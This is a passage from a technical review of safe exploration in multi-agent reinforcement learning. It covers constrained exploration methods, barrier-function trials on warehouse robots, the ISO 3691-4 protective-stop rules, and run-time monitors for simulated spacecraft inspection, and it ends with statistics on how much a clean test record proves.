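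Training the guide still requires violations. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, train the guide in a controlled environment where unsafe actions do no harm, and forbid violations only once the student starts on its task.

### E2C: new observations and team constraints

Aydeniz and colleagues apply a similar idea to teams. Their method, entropic exploration for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning (E2C), extends MAPPO-Lagrangian with a reward for new observations. It does not use an entropy bonus for actions.

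The reward has two versions. For simple observations, the algorithm sorts similar ones into groups and counts how often the agent has met each group during the episode. An observation that the agent has already met four times earns 1/4. For more complex observations, the reward is

ln(D + 1),

where D is the distance to the k-th nearest earlier observation. At a distance of 1 the agent earns 0.69, and at a distance of 0.1 it earns about 0.10. Each agent receives this reward for its own observations, so E2C is closer to the marginal objective than to the joint or mixture ones.

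E2C also has two versions, which define the constraint differently. With individual constraints, each agent has its own cost, limit and penalty weight, and it estimates costs from its own information. With a team constraint, all agents share one limit, one penalty weight and one cost, which can depend on their joint action. The team version can express a coupled constraint directly, but its cost estimates become harder to learn as the number of agents grows. In the comparisons, each individual limit was the team limit divided by the number of agents, so with ten agents, a team limit of 20 became an individual limit of 2.

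The paper adapts the cost bound of Gu and colleagues to team constraints, but the printed bound appears to fail when the constraints are coupled. It estimates the change in cost from one agent's new policy, while allowing all agents to change theirs. Suppose robots A and B each enter the aisle with probability 0.5, so they collide in 25% of meetings. If A keeps its policy and B raises its probability to 0.6, the collision rate rises to 30%. The estimated change for A is zero because its policy is the same. For a single decision, the correction term for larger policy changes is also zero, so the bound stays at 25%, below the actual rate. The experiments do not depend on this result, because the working algorithm replaces the bound with a clipped update and a Lagrangian penalty.

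#### Six simulated tasks

In the main task, 6, 8 or 10 rovers look for points of interest. A point counts only if a minimum number of rovers, usually three or four, observe it at the same time. The team receives its reward at the end of the episode and incurs a cost when rovers collide. Three other tasks, called particle environments, put three cooperating agents against an adversary that also learns. Depending on the task, the agents try to reach a landmark while deceiving the adversary, reach one while the adversary pushes them away, or catch a faster adversary. The last two tasks divide the joints of a simulated robot between two agents. One robot must not topple over or come close to a wall, and the other must keep away from moving bombs.

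| Tasks | Compared with | Result for E2C |
|---|---|---|
| Rovers | MAPPO without constraints | Similar reward, about half the cost |
| Deceiving an adversary | MAPPO-Lagrangian, with and without action entropy | Similar reward; the team version needed about half as many steps |
| Keeping away, catching an adversary | Same | More reliable learning; the other agents often stood still to avoid collisions |
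| Two robots with shared control | Same | Higher reward and lower cost |

The reduction of up to 50% comes from the comparison with teams that had no constraint at all. It shows that the rovers could become safer without losing reward, but a team with half as many collisions may still be far from safe. The cost limits for the rovers ranged from 20 to 75 per episode of 80 steps. If the team's cost is at most 1 per step, as the paper defines it, the highest limit allows collisions in 75 of the 80 steps. (The limits presumably apply to undiscounted totals, since with the listed discount factor of 0.9 such costs could never add up to more than 10.)

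With more rovers, the team constraint led to higher rewards than individual constraints. Aydeniz and colleagues attribute this to treating safety as a team-wide matter. Part of the difference may arise because the team constraint is looser. A shared budget lets one rover use what another leaves over, and the individual constraints are stricter still if a collision between two rovers counts against both their limits. The two versions did about equally well in two of the particle tasks.

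*Safe Entropic Agents under Team Constraints* (Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues, 2025), a shorter paper by the same group, reports results from two of the particle tasks. Both versions of E2C earned more reward than the constrained baseline, and the team version was the best in one task.

### The dispute over action entropy

Aydeniz and colleagues conclude that action entropy is harmful when a team has strict safety limits, but Massiani and colleagues found that it makes a single agent keep its distance from constraints. Differences in which actions the researchers evaluated, and when, explain much of this apparent contradiction.

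The evidence for teams comes from simulations of six rovers with a cost limit of 2, where any two rovers could observe a point together. The simulations compared three constrained learners under this limit: E2C, one with an action entropy bonus, and one with no entropy bonus. The learner with the action entropy bonus earned the least reward and kept exceeding the limit, so its penalty weights grew without bound. The learner with no entropy bonus had slightly lower costs than E2C but performed much worse at the task. When a point required four rovers and the limit was looser, E2C again earned the most reward, and the other two learners had similar costs.

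These results appear to come from the training episodes, in which the rovers sample random actions. Massiani and colleagues agree that such actions become less safe at higher temperatures if the penalty stays the same. Their positive results concern the most probable actions (the mode) after successful training.

| | Randomly sampled actions | Most probable actions |
|---|---|---|
| During training | Teams with action entropy did worst under a strict cost limit | No guarantee, since the policy may still be wrong |
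| After training | One agent becomes less safe as the temperature rises, unless the penalty rises too | One agent withstands disturbances better, up to a point |

The two positions are therefore compatible. The top left cell matters most for safe exploration because it describes what the robots do while they learn. In that cell, the objection to action entropy is sound in principle, and the aisle example shows why it is stronger for teams.

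However, the rover experiment is weaker evidence than it may seem. The paper lists an entropy coefficient of 0.001 and reports no tests of other values. With a coefficient this small, an optimal entropy-regularised policy would make an action that is worse by just 0.01 e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times less likely than the better action. If the baseline used this coefficient, its problems probably came from the learning process and not from the policy that the bonus favours in the long run.

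E2C also received a reward for each new observation, which increased with the value of the point of interest that the rover had found, while the other learners received only the team reward at the end. Some of E2C's advantage may therefore come from more frequent and more informative feedback rather than from observation entropy. Yang and Spaan's experiments also suggest that action entropy need not prevent an agent from meeting a cost limit. In their tests, it led to policies that were safe but explored too little.

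It is not yet known whether action entropy also makes the mode of a team's policy safer. The single-agent argument seems to apply partly to teams. Two robots in open space can each choose freely between two actions, which gives a total entropy of 1.39, but at the aisle they can have at most 0.69 without risking a collision. An entropy bonus should therefore encourage them to avoid meeting there. E2C's experiments do not test this, because they do not compare modes at different temperatures or under disturbances.

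Taking the mode is also more complicated for a team. Suppose an aisle has room for only two of three robots, and a central controller picks each pair with equal probability. Each robot then enters two thirds of the time, so if the robots separately take their own most probable action, all three enter. The mode is safe here only if the robots together choose one of the most probable joint actions.

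A designer can avoid much of the dispute by restricting the actions first, using a method like Cai and colleagues' for one agent or a contract shield for separate robots.

State entropy does not remove the need for such protection, because an agent that seeks new states may enter dangerous ones. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also proves that no entropy bonus, whether for actions, states or both, can solve a problem that requires maximizing the worst-case reward over a range of transition probabilities. A team that needs protection against uncertain dynamics, such as a slippery floor, therefore needs another method.

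### Credit for exploring together

If each agent earns a reward for its own new observations, several agents may explore the same places. In *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration*, Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer (2026) try to reward each agent only for what it adds to the team's exploration. Their reward compares the agent's actual observation with a counterfactual in which the agent still has its previous observation and its teammates have their current ones.

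The algorithm first compresses each agent's observation to four numbers and combines them into a joint description. It uses distances between joint descriptions to set a radius, then counts how many of the agent's past observations lie within that radius of its actual observation (n) and of the counterfactual one (m). The raw score is

ψ(n + 1) − ψ(m + 1),

where ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. The algorithm reverses the sign, turns the result into a positive number and caps it at 5. With n = 1 and m = 6, the agent has moved somewhere less familiar and earns about 1.66. With the numbers the other way round, it earns about 0.21. The text of the paper describes the reward as higher when an observation fits the team's past behaviour, but the sign reversal in the algorithm favours unfamiliar observations.

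The hardest tests had a single point of interest that three to six rovers had to observe at the same time, with no rovers to spare. Rovers with rewards for their own observations never managed this, while those with the new reward learned to do it. A combination of both rewards often sped up early learning, but it helped less when the task depended heavily on coordination. (This combination adds two rewards and is unrelated to the mixture entropy of Zamboni and colleagues.)

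These experiments include no cost function for unsafe behavior. In the hardest task, the reward helps all the rovers gather around one point, where collisions would be most likely. The reward would therefore need to be combined with a safety constraint or filter before anyone used it on real robots.

*Cooperative Risk-Aware Exploration in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Using Algorithmic Altruism* (2026) includes risk in the calculation. It credits each robot with the amount by which its path reduces the entropy of the team's map of uncertainty. The risk for robot i at a given place is

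known risk + βᵢ × unknown risk,

where the unknown risk depends on the paths of all the robots. The number βᵢ sets how much robot i counts unknown risk. At a place with a known risk of 0.1 and an unknown risk of 0.5, a robot with β = 1 counts a total of 0.6, while one with β = 0.2 counts only 0.2. A cheap robot with a low β can thus scout an area before a more valuable one enters. This spreads risk sensibly across a team, but it deliberately accepts some danger and so does not enforce a hard constraint.

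### Exploration that preserves the team's return

Exploration can also disrupt cooperation that a team has already learned. If one robot leaves its usual route to look at something new, its teammates may no longer know how to respond. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) presents EFXplorer, which maximises novelty provided the team's expected return does not fall below that of an earlier policy.

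The method uses an epigraph form like that of Def-MARL. Each agent has an exploration budget, a target for how much novelty it should collect. The algorithm scores every joint action for each agent by

min( task advantage, novelty surplus ),

where the task advantage is the expected gain in team return over the earlier policy, and the novelty surplus is the expected novelty minus the remaining budget. An action that lowers the expected return by 0.2 scores no more than −0.2, however novel it is. An action that raises the return by 0.5 but has a surplus of only 0.1 scores 0.1. After each round, the algorithm looks for episodes that beat a running reference for the team's return. It picks the one with the most novelty and moves the budgets towards the novelty collected there.

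In one test, eight agents had to pass through a narrow corridor, four from each side, to reach goals at the opposite end. Agents that headed straight for their goals collided and blocked the corridor. With EFXplorer, the agents ignored novelty when it would have led them into a wall, but made small detours to let others pass. Simply adding a novelty bonus to the task reward worked at a weight of 0.1, but did worse at 0.02 and at 1.

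Son and colleagues measured novelty separately for each agent, by how long it would take to reach its current state from the states it had already visited in the episode. This worked better than measuring the novelty of joint states, which seems to contradict the case for crediting agents with joint exploration. They attribute the difference to the difficulty of estimating distances among so many joint states. Aydeniz and colleagues likewise expect their estimates to become less accurate in larger teams. The tasks also differ, because the corridor agents receive continuous feedback on their distance to the goal, whereas the rovers are rewarded only if enough of them find the same point. Joint credit probably helps most when a small team must discover a coordinated action without such feedback.

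EFXplorer's constraint protects the team's average return, not its safety. It discourages collisions only to the extent that they lower the return, and the practical algorithm only approximates the constraint. Son and colleagues suggest extending the method to also handle safety constraints, which would require including a separate measure of safety in the minimum.

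## Trials on physical robots and practice in warehouses and inspection

Physical robots using learned barrier functions have driven among pedestrians and stayed at least 0.7 metres away from them. The robots did not explore, because researchers had already trained the barrier functions on recordings. In working warehouses, planned routes and certified stops keep robots apart, and Amazon's published fleet models are trained on logs. In simulated spacecraft inspection, agents learn by trial and error while a monitor corrects dangerous commands. The physical trials are too few and too short to show how often such systems fail.

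### Learned barrier functions on a warehouse floor

In *Safe Human Robot Navigation in Warehouse Scenario*, Farrell, Li and colleagues (2025) combined learned barrier functions with OpenRMF, an open-source fleet manager. OpenRMF assigns each robot a destination, and a controller on the robot uses the barrier functions to set its speed and steering. The researchers drove three kinds of wheeled robot (Freight, Jackal and Megarover) by remote control for about ten minutes each and recorded 30 minutes of two pedestrians walking.

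Training a barrier function requires examples of unsafe states. The researchers created these without causing collisions by placing imaginary obstacles along the recorded paths and combining recordings of robots with recordings of pedestrians or other robots. They counted any state with a separation below 0.7 metres as unsafe. The moments just before were harder to label, because the robot might still have been able to turn away. The algorithm labelled such a state safe only if some command led from it to a state that was safe and similar to the recorded data.

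Each kind of robot also needed its own motion model. The Freight and the Jackal can accelerate at 2.15 metres per second squared, but the Megarover only at 0.6. If they brake as hard as they accelerate, a Freight travelling at 1.5 metres per second needs about 0.5 metres to stop, and a Megarover at the same speed needs about 1.9 metres.

At each step, the controller compares up to 35 combinations of speed and turning rate. It predicts where each one leads, discards those that a barrier function rates as unsafe, and picks the best of the rest for reaching the goal. It assumes that other robots will not react, but it accounts for their speed and heading, which avoids the error of two filtered robots each assuming the other is standing still. If no combination is left, the rule returns no action, just as a filter returns none when its problem has no solution.

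The first tests covered 27 combinations of one to three robots, three top speeds, and either two fixed obstacles or one or two pedestrians. With ten runs each, this makes 270 runs. According to the results section, the robots always reached their goals without a collision and kept the required 0.7 metres. (The paper's conclusion says only "nearly all scenarios".)

In a second set of tests, OpenRMF sent the robots to collect and deliver imaginary packages while pedestrians crossed the floor.

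| Robots | Pedestrians | Minimum distance (m) | Path length (m) | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four, up to 1.0 m/s | 0 | 0.76 | 17.9 | 0.66 |
| Four, up to 1.0 m/s | 1 | 0.72 | 18.7 | 0.65 |
| Four, up to 1.0 m/s | 2 | 0.71 | 19.5 | 0.63 |
| Two, up to 1.5 m/s | 0 | 0.93 | 15.7 | 1.07 |
| Two, up to 1.5 m/s | 1 | 0.83 | 16.8 | 1.07 |
| Two, up to 1.5 m/s | 2 | 0.74 | 18.6 | 1.03 |

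The four robots came within a centimetre of the limit, and the two faster ones took paths 19% longer with two pedestrians than with none. These figures leave out the times when OpenRMF held robots at junctions, so they understate the delays. Those holds also helped the barrier functions keep the robots apart.

Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that the system is conservative in crowds and at higher speeds. With more robots and obstacles, it rejected the faster commands more often. Among fixed obstacles, three robots with a top speed of 1.5 metres per second averaged 1.29, compared with 1.39 for a single robot. Robots also kept larger distances from faster pedestrians, whose next positions are harder to predict. This trend was clearest for one robot with two pedestrians, where the distance grew from 0.92 to 1.14 metres as the speeds increased, but it did not appear for two or three robots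 with two pedestrians.

A motion-capture system measured the positions of all robots and pedestrians. The trial therefore provides little evidence about robots that must detect people with their own sensors, which can miss someone behind a shelf.

### Reserved routes and protective stops

A common way to keep warehouse robots apart is to reserve space for them in advance. *A Demonstration of Continuous Lifelong Conflict-Aware AGV Routing with Kinematic Constraints* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that stores the time intervals when a robot will occupy each cell of the floor. The planner fits each new route into the gaps, then reserves the cells along it. If robot A has reserved a cell from second 10 to second 13, robot B can cross it earlier or later, or take another route.

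Wu and colleagues include acceleration, braking and turning in their calculations, because planners that ignore them can cause unforeseen collisions. They demonstrated their system on small Sony Toio robots. Reserving cells prevents collisions only if the robots keep to schedule. A robot with a slipping wheel may still be in a cell when the next robot arrives.

*CARVS* (2026) presents a planner for warehouses in which people, who do not reserve their routes, pick the goods and robots carry them to packing stations. The planner assumes that robots and people never collide, so it depends on a separate safety system in which each robot detects people with a laser scanner and avoids them.

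The international standard for such systems is ISO 3691-4, whose current edition, *Industrial trucks* (2023), covers driverless trucks, including autonomous mobile robots. It defines a protective stop as a safety-related stop that a protective device triggers. The device can be a pressure-sensitive bumper or a "virtual bumper", a sensor that detects obstacles without contact. Because the device can stop the truck itself, the stop does not depend on a learned planner working correctly. *prEN ISO 3691-4* (2026), from the Estonian standards body EVS, is a draft of a revision now in progress.

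*ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), by the certification company TÜV Rheinland, explains the previous edition of the standard. A truck must stop before its rigid parts or its load touch a stationary person in its path. An older European standard required only that the sensor produce a signal to stop the truck, so under the 2020 rule the assessment also covers the brakes. Person detection and brake control must both reach performance level d, the second highest of five levels of reliability. In ISO 13849-1, the general standard for machine controls, this means less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. Where a truck has to switch off its person detection, other limits apply, such as a maximum speed of 0.3 metres per second in one case.

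TÜV Rheinland notes that the standard does not cover people who step sideways into a truck's path. The rule about stationary people is also not enough to keep two trucks apart. Trucks that meet head-on, like the two robots in the aisle, need room for both stopping distances, so a sensor set for a stationary person may trigger the brakes too late. Planned routes prevent such meetings, and protective stops deal with obstacles the planner does not know about.

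### What the learned fleet models learn from

*DeepFleet* (2025), from Amazon Robotics, describes four neural networks that predict how warehouse robots will move. They learn from the production logs of Amazon's fleet of hundreds of thousands of robots. The most accurate one trained on about 5 million robot-hours. It learned to assign a high probability to the action each robot took next, so it imitates existing traffic and does not explore.

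The researchers tested the models on seven days of data from seven warehouse floors that they had left out of training. Each model predicted the next 60 seconds of movement. The best model's predicted paths differed from the real ones by 8.7 metres on average, even after an adjustment for differences in timing. Its estimate of how much time robots lose to congestion was off by 3.4%. Such a model may be useful for one of its intended uses, forecasting congestion, but it is far too imprecise to prevent collisions.

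When the best model simulates a whole fleet, a fixed rule resolves conflicts. A robot may move only if it can reserve all the cells it needs, and otherwise it waits. If the existing system prevents almost all collisions, its logs contain very few examples of what leads to them, which limits what a model can learn about safety from those logs.

Other learned systems also leave collision avoidance to a conventional planner. *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to decide the order in which a planner routes the robots. This improved results by an average of 25% over the same planner without learning. In a related case without mobile robots, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control* (2026) learns from recorded data how to regulate the flow of packages on conveyors.

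A method from Amazon Robotics comes closer to exploring on a working warehouse floor. *Model-Free Adaptive Parameter Tuning for Efficient Multi-Robot Warehouse Operations* (Tokekar, Benosman and colleagues, 2026) considers warehouses where shelves stand in dense blocks. To fetch a shelf from the middle, robots must first move others out of the way, either to another block, which fills the travel lanes, or within the same block, which takes longer. A number in the planner's cost function determines which option it favors.

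The method raises and lowers this number in a slow wave with a period of about 52 minutes, and measures whether the warehouse retrieves more shelves when the number is higher or lower. It then shifts the average in the better direction. In simulations, the largest with more than a thousand robots, this retrieved 5.0% more shelves on average than settings tuned for a different floor or fleet. When half of the workstations closed partway through a run, the gain was 8.4%.

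This is a fairly harmless form of exploration during operation. The number changes how the planner ranks plans, not which movements it allows, so a bad value should waste time but not cause collisions. Tokekar and colleagues report only simulations.

### Inspecting a spacecraft with and without a monitor

A spacecraft cannot make a protective stop, because it keeps drifting when its thrusters are off. Researchers therefore use a run-time monitor, a safety filter based on barrier functions. *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) compares training with and without one. In the simulated task, a 12-kilogram spacecraft flies around a larger one, modelled as a sphere with a radius of 10 metres. It has to view almost all of the points on the sphere while the Sun lights them.

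| Constraint | Limit |
|---|---|
| Separation | The inspector must always be able to brake before touching the target |
| Speed near the target | 0.2 m/s, plus 0.77 m/s for each 100 m of distance |
| Speed along any axis | 5 m/s |
| Distance | At most 800 m from the target |
| Loss of thrust | No collision with the target in the next 500 seconds if the thrusters fail |
| Sensor | Must not point near the Sun |
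| Temperature, battery, rotation | At most 10 °C, at least 1 kilojoule, at most 2 degrees per second |

Fuel use lowers the reward here but is not a constraint. The monitor treats only separation as strictly hard. It can relax the other constraints if they conflict, at a very high penalty.

At the start of training, policies without a monitor violated some constraint for almost the whole episode, while those with a monitor rarely did. The monitor also sped up early learning, because a crash ends the episode and agents without a monitor had little time to learn. Agents with one inspected almost all the points from the beginning.

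After training, the researchers tested ten policies of each kind on the same 100 starting situations. Both kinds completed the inspection. The table gives averages, with fuel use measured as the total change in speed that the thrusters produced.

| | Trained and tested without monitor | Trained and tested with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Time with any violation | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| Time above the speed limit near the target | 4.2% | 0.001% |
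| Time with unsafe separation | 0.14% | 0% |
| Time on course for a collision if thrust fails | 1.0% | 0% |
| Fuel use | 10.9 m/s | 15.9 m/s |
| Duration | 3,031 s | 3,264 s |

The monitor prevented most violations but increased fuel use by 46% and time by 8%. Most of the remaining violations were of the limit of 5 metres per second along each axis, which the policies without a monitor never broke. A spacecraft can exceed this limit and still obey the distance-dependent one only if it is more than 620 metres from the target, so almost all of these violations happened far from the target, where a collision was not imminent.

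The monitor also stayed on during the tests, so the comparison does not show whether training behind a monitor produces a policy that is safe without one. There is some reason to doubt that it does, because the learning algorithm used the actions the policy proposed even when the monitor had replaced them, which gave the policy little direct incentive to stop proposing unsafe ones.

### Three inspectors at once

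Dunlap, Hamilton and Hobbs (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Multiagent Spacecraft Inspection*, extended the task to three spacecraft that share one policy. The constraints are largely the same, with an additional rule that the inspectors must not collide with each other. Two of them may approach each other no faster than

√(4 × a × gap),

where a is the braking capacity of one spacecraft. This assumes that both brake. With a thrust of 1 newton, a is about 0.083 metres per second squared, so at a gap of 10 metres they may approach each other at 1.8 metres per second. If one loses its thrusters, the other needs about 20 metres to prevent a collision. The rule for loss of thrust does not help, because it considers only collisions with the target.

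The monitor needs the exact position and velocity of every inspector. The policies receive less information, and the researchers tested several ways of representing the other inspectors' positions in the policies' input. The best one gave the distance to the nearest inspector in each of 100 directions. The researchers reported a success rate of 100% for every version after training with three agents, and close to that during training. Teams of four and five using copies of the same policy also succeeded. A single spacecraft succeeded about 90% of the time at best.

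In one example with the best version, each inspector used less than 2 metres per second of fuel, far less than the single inspectors in the earlier study. However, the reward penalised fuel use five times as heavily as in that study, so the difference does not show that teams save fuel.

The study gives only limited evidence about safety. Dunlap and colleagues trained all the teams with the monitor on, so there is no comparison without it. They count a collision as a failed episode but do not report how often the inspectors broke the other constraints. Their success rates are interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores. This makes comparisons between methods more stable, but it can hide rare failures.

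### A quadrotor in place of a spacecraft

Some of the same researchers tested a monitor on hardware. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) used a quadrotor in a caged laboratory to represent the inspecting spacecraft. In most tests, 1 metre in the laboratory represented 65 metres in space. The policies had learned in simulation without a monitor and did not learn during the flights.

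In six tests, the quadrotor followed a path that a computer had simulated. Two of these tests used the same policy, one with the monitor and one without. The monitor often slowed the spacecraft, which cut fuel use by 10 metres per second of delta-v but left some points uninspected. Adding a monitor after training reduced fuel use in this case, whereas training with one had increased it.

The researchers then repeated three tests using the quadrotor's measured position as input. One test used a controller designed to steer towards the target. With simulated positions, the monitor had kept the simulated spacecraft at the required distance of 10 metres, although the quadrotor strayed slightly inside. With measured positions, both crossed the limit, but the monitor still prevented a full collision and held the spacecraft close to the boundary. The researchers suggest using barrier functions that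 allow for disturbances, which would need a larger margin.

Noisy measurements also made the policy's thrust commands fluctuate, and the quadrotor drifted towards a wall. A second monitor, which the laboratory uses to protect its equipment, prevented a crash. The nine tests show that a monitor can work on real hardware, but that a proof that assumes exact positions does not hold for measured ones. Each test involved only one vehicle, and the researchers leave teams to future work.

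### How much a clean record proves

If a system fails with probability p in each run and the runs are independent, the probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n. Zero failures in 300 runs therefore rule out only failure rates above about 1%.

| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
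|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 270 | 1.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

The warehouse trial had 270 runs in its first set of tests, so even if none failed, the failure rate could be as high as 1.1%. If one run came too close to an obstacle, as the wording of the conclusion might suggest, the rate could be as high as about 1.7%. At a rate of 1%, a fleet of 1,000 robots each making 100 trips a day would have about 1,000 failures a day. A laboratory that completed 50 runs a day would need more than 160 years to show that the rate is below one in a million.

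The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble later use. The 270 runs shared the same software and a few robots, and each combination of conditions was tested in only ten runs. For three robots and two pedestrians at the highest speed, those ten runs alone rule out only failure rates above 26%. The spacecraft study tested its monitored policies in 1,000 episodes, but the policies came from only ten training runs. A flaw that appears in 10% of training runs could easily be absent from all ten.

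Operating fleets accumulate far more hours than trials do, but their accident records reflect all their layers of protection combined. If a planner causes a dangerous situation once in 1,000 hours, and the protective stop fails in one such situation out of 10,000, there will be one accident in 10 million hours. A learned planner that causes dangerous situations 100 times as often would raise this to one in 100,000 hours, yet a fleet of 100 such robots running around the clock would still have about an even chance of getting through a month without an accident. To assess the learned planner separately, an operator would have to count how often the protective stops intervene. Across this fleet, they would intervene about ten times an hour, compared with once every ten hours under the original planner, so the difference would be obvious within a day.
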